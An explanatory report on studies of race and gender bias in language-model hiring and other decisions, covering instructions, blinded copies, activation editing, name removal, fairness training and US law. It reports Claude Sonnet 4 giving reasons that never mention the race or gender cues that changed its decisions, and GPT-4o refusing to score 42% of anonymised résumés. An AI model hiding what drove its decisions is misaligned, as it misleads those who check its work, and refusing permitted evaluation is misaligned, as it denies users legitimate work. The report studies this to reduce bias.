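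These results limit Anthropic's finding but do not refute it. Christian and Mazor did not test Claude 2.0, and their three instructions were each about a sentence long, with no legal threat and no explicit ban on favouring disadvantaged groups. The full legal warning might have kept Claude 2.0's answers close to its blinded ones, but the 2023 study contains no evidence that it did. Of the three instructions, the one most like the redaction request moved both newer models' answers furthest from their blinded ones.

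### Consulting a blinded copy

An operator can start a fresh copy of a language model that never receives an applicant's race, whereas a person who knows it cannot forget it on request. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for prompting such a copy and reading its reply. The original model then made the final decision.

To test how models use the reply, the researchers prepared the redacted text themselves and inserted the copy's "yes" or "no" into the conversation. Both models mostly followed that reply. With each of the three short instructions, the answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no significant preference for any group remained. Cotta and Maddison tested a related method, in which the model rewrites the text to hide a trait, inserts a randomly chosen value for it and then decides. This reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of model and task,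 most of which were not decisions from the 2023 dataset.

Anyone who already has a properly redacted text could use the blinded copy's answer directly. Consultation is more useful if the model can redact the text itself, and it leaves a readable record of what the copy received and whether the original model used the copy's answer. It also takes more computation and time.

When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they often did not. GPT-4.1 called a copy in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without them. The figures for Qwen were 30% and 8%. When told only not to discriminate, each model used the tool in at most 1% of cases.

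The redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in these calls, but when told to ignore them, it left in gendered pronouns a third of the time. Qwen did so in 78% of its calls, and sometimes passed on the person's race as well.

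## Realistic hiring tasks and remedies other than instructions

The 2023 test describes each person in a single paragraph, and Anthropic's researchers warned that longer documents such as résumés might change the results. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that results do change in hiring tasks in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. The same instructions left almost no gap between groups in a short prompt, but clear gaps once the prompt named a company and described its culture.

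### Instructions in a realistic hiring prompt

Karvonen and Marks took more than 100 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns, so that each seemed to belong to a Black or white man or woman. The model decided whether to interview each candidate. The gap between two groups is the difference in their shares of "yes" answers. To test the racial gap, the researchers compared the number of résumés that received a "yes" only with a Black candidate's name to the number that received one only with a white candidate's name. This test accounts for which group each changed answer favors, unlike the comparison with paraphrases in *Compared to What?*.

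Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. One was the 2023 legal warning, slightly adapted. The others were a short reminder of discrimination law, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement of fair hiring principles.

With a short prompt, the average racial gap was under 2 percentage points in four open models, whose weights anyone can download. The realistic prompt also said the job was at Meta, listed its locations and included the culture page from the company's careers site. The average gap then rose to 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to 11 to 12 points in Mistral Small 24B, always in favour of Black candidates. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less.

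Those averages cover all four instructions. The results for the 2023 legal warning alone are:

| Model | Advantage of Black candidates, short prompt (points) | Advantage of Black candidates, Meta prompt (points) | Advantage of women, Meta prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
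| Gemma-3 12B | 0.0 | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

On Mistral, the warning did much better than the other instructions, which left racial gaps of 13 to 15 points. On Gemini, it did worse than the short legal reminder, which left a gap of 6.2 points. An employer could not have known in advance which instruction to choose. Each figure is based on roughly 220 to 240 pairs of applications, so a gap of 4 points comes from only nine or ten pairs, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

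Part of the growth could be a ceiling effect, because the models approved most candidates in the short prompt and far fewer in the realistic one. But this explains little of Gemini's result, because its racial gap under the legal warning grew even in log-odds, from roughly 0.08 to 0.44. A more important limitation is that all the published results include an anti-bias instruction, so they don't show how much larger the gaps would have been without one.

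It is unclear what in the company text causes the gap. Meta's page included a quotation about needing "as many different voices as we can get", so Karvonen and Marks deleted the whole section on diversity and tested the three commercial models again. The gaps stayed about the same size. Text from General Motors and from Palantir, for a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction.

### What the models' reasoning left out

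Karvonen and Marks report no measurable racial gap when the prompt asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, although GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by nearly 4 points on average. For Claude, the comparison also changes the model, from Sonnet 4 to the older 3.5 Sonnet.

The improvement did not last when the prompt also required candidates to be in roughly the top 10% of their profession. Racial gaps then averaged 7.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.4 for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. With the 2023 legal warning alone, Claude's gap was 11.8 points, the largest under any of the four instructions. Claude also accepted more than half of the candidates despite the requirement, perhaps because it judged each résumé without others to rank it against.

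Karvonen and Marks examined Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed when the name and pronouns changed. None of the reasoning mentioned race or gender as a factor. In one example, the model's stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her military experience was transferable to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and one of the stated reasons was that he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

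Some of these decisions might have changed with any new name, even another white man's, which the study did not test. Still, someone who read only the explanation for Todd Baker would find nothing wrong with it, so checking for discrimination requires comparing decisions across candidates.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, and found that asking them for a reason reduced hiring by 15% to 40%. Neither that request nor a statement about the company's commitment to diversity and fairness reliably narrowed the differences between men and women.

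### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy that does not depend on the model following an instruction. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Earlier research found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. If race is one of them, someone with access to the activations can remove the difference along that direction. The procedure has four steps:

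1. Run the model on prompts from the 2023 dataset about white people and about Black people, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its usual variation, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Find where the two averages lie along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to *b* along *u* and leave the rest of it unchanged.

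For an activation *v*, the last step is:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose the average is 2 for white people and 6 for Black people. The midpoint is 4, so the edit moves activations at 2.5 and 5.5 to 4, and later layers receive the same value for both. The researchers repeated the procedure for gender and applied both edits at every layer and token. In early trials they set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

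In the four open models, the edit reduced every average gap to below 2.5 points. Gemma-3 12B's racial gap fell from 9.9 points to 1.8 with the 2023 legal warning and Meta's text. Gaps under single instructions were sometimes larger. When asked to check for hidden assumptions, the same model still favoured women by 5.4 points. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller one.

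The edit that equalized treatment sometimes also changed the overall acceptance rate. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates with the Meta prompt, averaged over the four instructions. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap cannot explain why both rates ended above 59%. Mistral's rates fell from 34% for white candidates and 46% for Black candidates to about 33% for both. A comparison with blinded résumés would have shown which of these changes were corrections.

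The remedy also requires access to the model's weights, so an employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude over the internet cannot apply it, although the companies that run those models could. The study covered only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women), so it is unknown whether the method would work for age, which has many values and no obvious midpoint between two groups.

### Removing names

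An employer without access to a model's weights can still remove the applicant's name before the model receives the application. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared removing the name with giving the model an instruction. The researchers converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each one in turn with 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

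Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average. An instruction to ignore the name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name, had no significant effect, leaving a difference of 0.14 points. The researchers tested only one wording, as they acknowledge, so another might have worked better.

They then used a program that finds personal information and replaces it with a placeholder. It replaced every name, and nearly all of the gender difference disappeared. This had to happen, because the men's and women's résumés were identical without the names. The experiment shows that the program can find Japanese names reliably, but not that removing names is enough for real applications, which differ in other ways, such as the photograph on a standard Japanese résumé.

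GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained the placeholder, so the researchers left that model out of the analysis. They attribute the refusals to the model's safety filter.

Karvonen and Marks tested what happens when an anonymous résumé still contains a clue to race. They removed the names and added membership of the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). In the Meta prompt, two of the four open models favoured the graduates of the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points.

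A college can also signal prestige or region, so race may not explain the whole effect. But editing the activations reduced the gaps, even though the researchers had derived the edit from prompts unrelated to these colleges, which suggests that race accounts for much of the effect. The edit could also overcorrect. With the 2023 legal warning, it moved Gemma-3 12B from favouring the Black colleges by 8.6 points to favouring the white ones by 4.5.

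An employer could also delete the college, but it may be relevant to the job. Removing more information to hide a person's race leaves less for judging the application.

### Training for equal treatment

A developer could instead train a model to treat groups alike, so that employers would not have to add anything to their prompts. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They first trained it on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. The resulting model treated groups nearly alike but was not very helpful, so they then used reinforcement learning to make it more helpful. In this step, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

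This ordinary training widened the gaps by race and gender on the 2023 scenarios, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training enlarges such differences. The reward model was part of the cause. It gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. That difference alone doesn't affect training, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers slightly higher under the prompt that had produced them, even when the answers contained no demographic words. This rewards a model for writing differently for different groups.

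To counter this, the researchers built pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and added a penalty for unequal answers. Comparing the scores directly would be unfair, since the reward model may score everything higher under one of the two prompts. In their most successful method, a program therefore rewrites the answers meant for a man so that they refer to a woman, and the reward model scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. The same happens in reverse. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences in average score under the two prompts, the penalty is proportional to:

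½ (d₁² + d₂²)

The penalty is zero when the answers written for each person would serve the other equally well.

Three other language models rated the resulting answers to open-ended requests as more even-handed than those from ordinary training. The results on the 2023 scenarios were weaker. All four methods tested slowed the growth of the gap, but none prevented it. When the training data also included prompts for which race or gender matters, the gap grew as large as it did with no penalty.

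One possible reason is that the training prompts were mostly requests for advice or information, not for decisions about someone else. Training on decisions might work better. For now, there is less evidence for this method than for editing activations, which nearly closed the gaps when Karvonen and Marks tested it on a hiring task.

### Whether to remove positive discrimination

All these remedies assume that the goal is equal treatment, but sometimes it isn't. Demir and colleagues labelled 379 of their 2,582 pairs as cases where the answer should differ, for example because a health risk differs, and another 466 as cases where either approach is reasonable. They call these labels contestable, and a preference for a historically disadvantaged group in hiring is even more so.

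Anthropic's researchers declined to settle the question. They noted that affirmative action and compensatory justice (the idea that people are owed a remedy for past wrongs) are still debated, and that policies vary around the world. They said they wanted to give companies, governments and non-profits "a dial to control the extent" of discrimination.

The argument for leaving some preference in place is that applicants do not start out equal. Employers in the large American audit by Kline and colleagues still replied less often to applicants with Black names, and a model that favours Black applicants might offset some of that disadvantage. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, an American civil rights organisation, stresses that Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people "already face persistent barriers to opportunity".

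The opposing view is that a preference wrongs the person who loses a job because of it, whatever its purpose. Andrea Lucas took this position in March 2025 as acting chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Lucas said in an EEOC statement that there is no "good" or even acceptable race or sex discrimination, no matter the employer's motive.

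Even a supporter of affirmative action has reason to object to the preferences in these models. Nobody chose them, applicants cannot see them, and their size depends on details such as whether the prompt includes a company's culture page. They are also poorly targeted as compensation. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men but offered the women lower pay. The models in the audit by Wang and colleagues disfavoured disabled candidates.

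The law limits the choice for American employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, sex and certain other traits. According to the EEOC's *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work*, Title VII protects all racial groups and both sexes equally, and an employer can break the law if race or sex is even part of the motive for a decision. The decisions listed in the document include selecting candidates for interviews, which Karvonen and Marks measured.

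In June 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule that some federal appeals courts had used to require stronger evidence from majority-group plaintiffs than from others. CUPA-HR, an association for human resources staff in higher education, reports that Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued after the department gave a promotion to a lesbian woman and later demoted Ames. The justices unanimously found the rule inconsistent with Title VII and sent the case back to the lower court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*.

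A white applicant could therefore bring a claim against an employer whose model favoured Black candidates, under the same standard of evidence as a Black applicant in the opposite situation. It is less clear how the motive requirement applies when the preference comes from a model without the employer's knowledge. *Ames* did not involve software, and the EEOC's page does not address the question.
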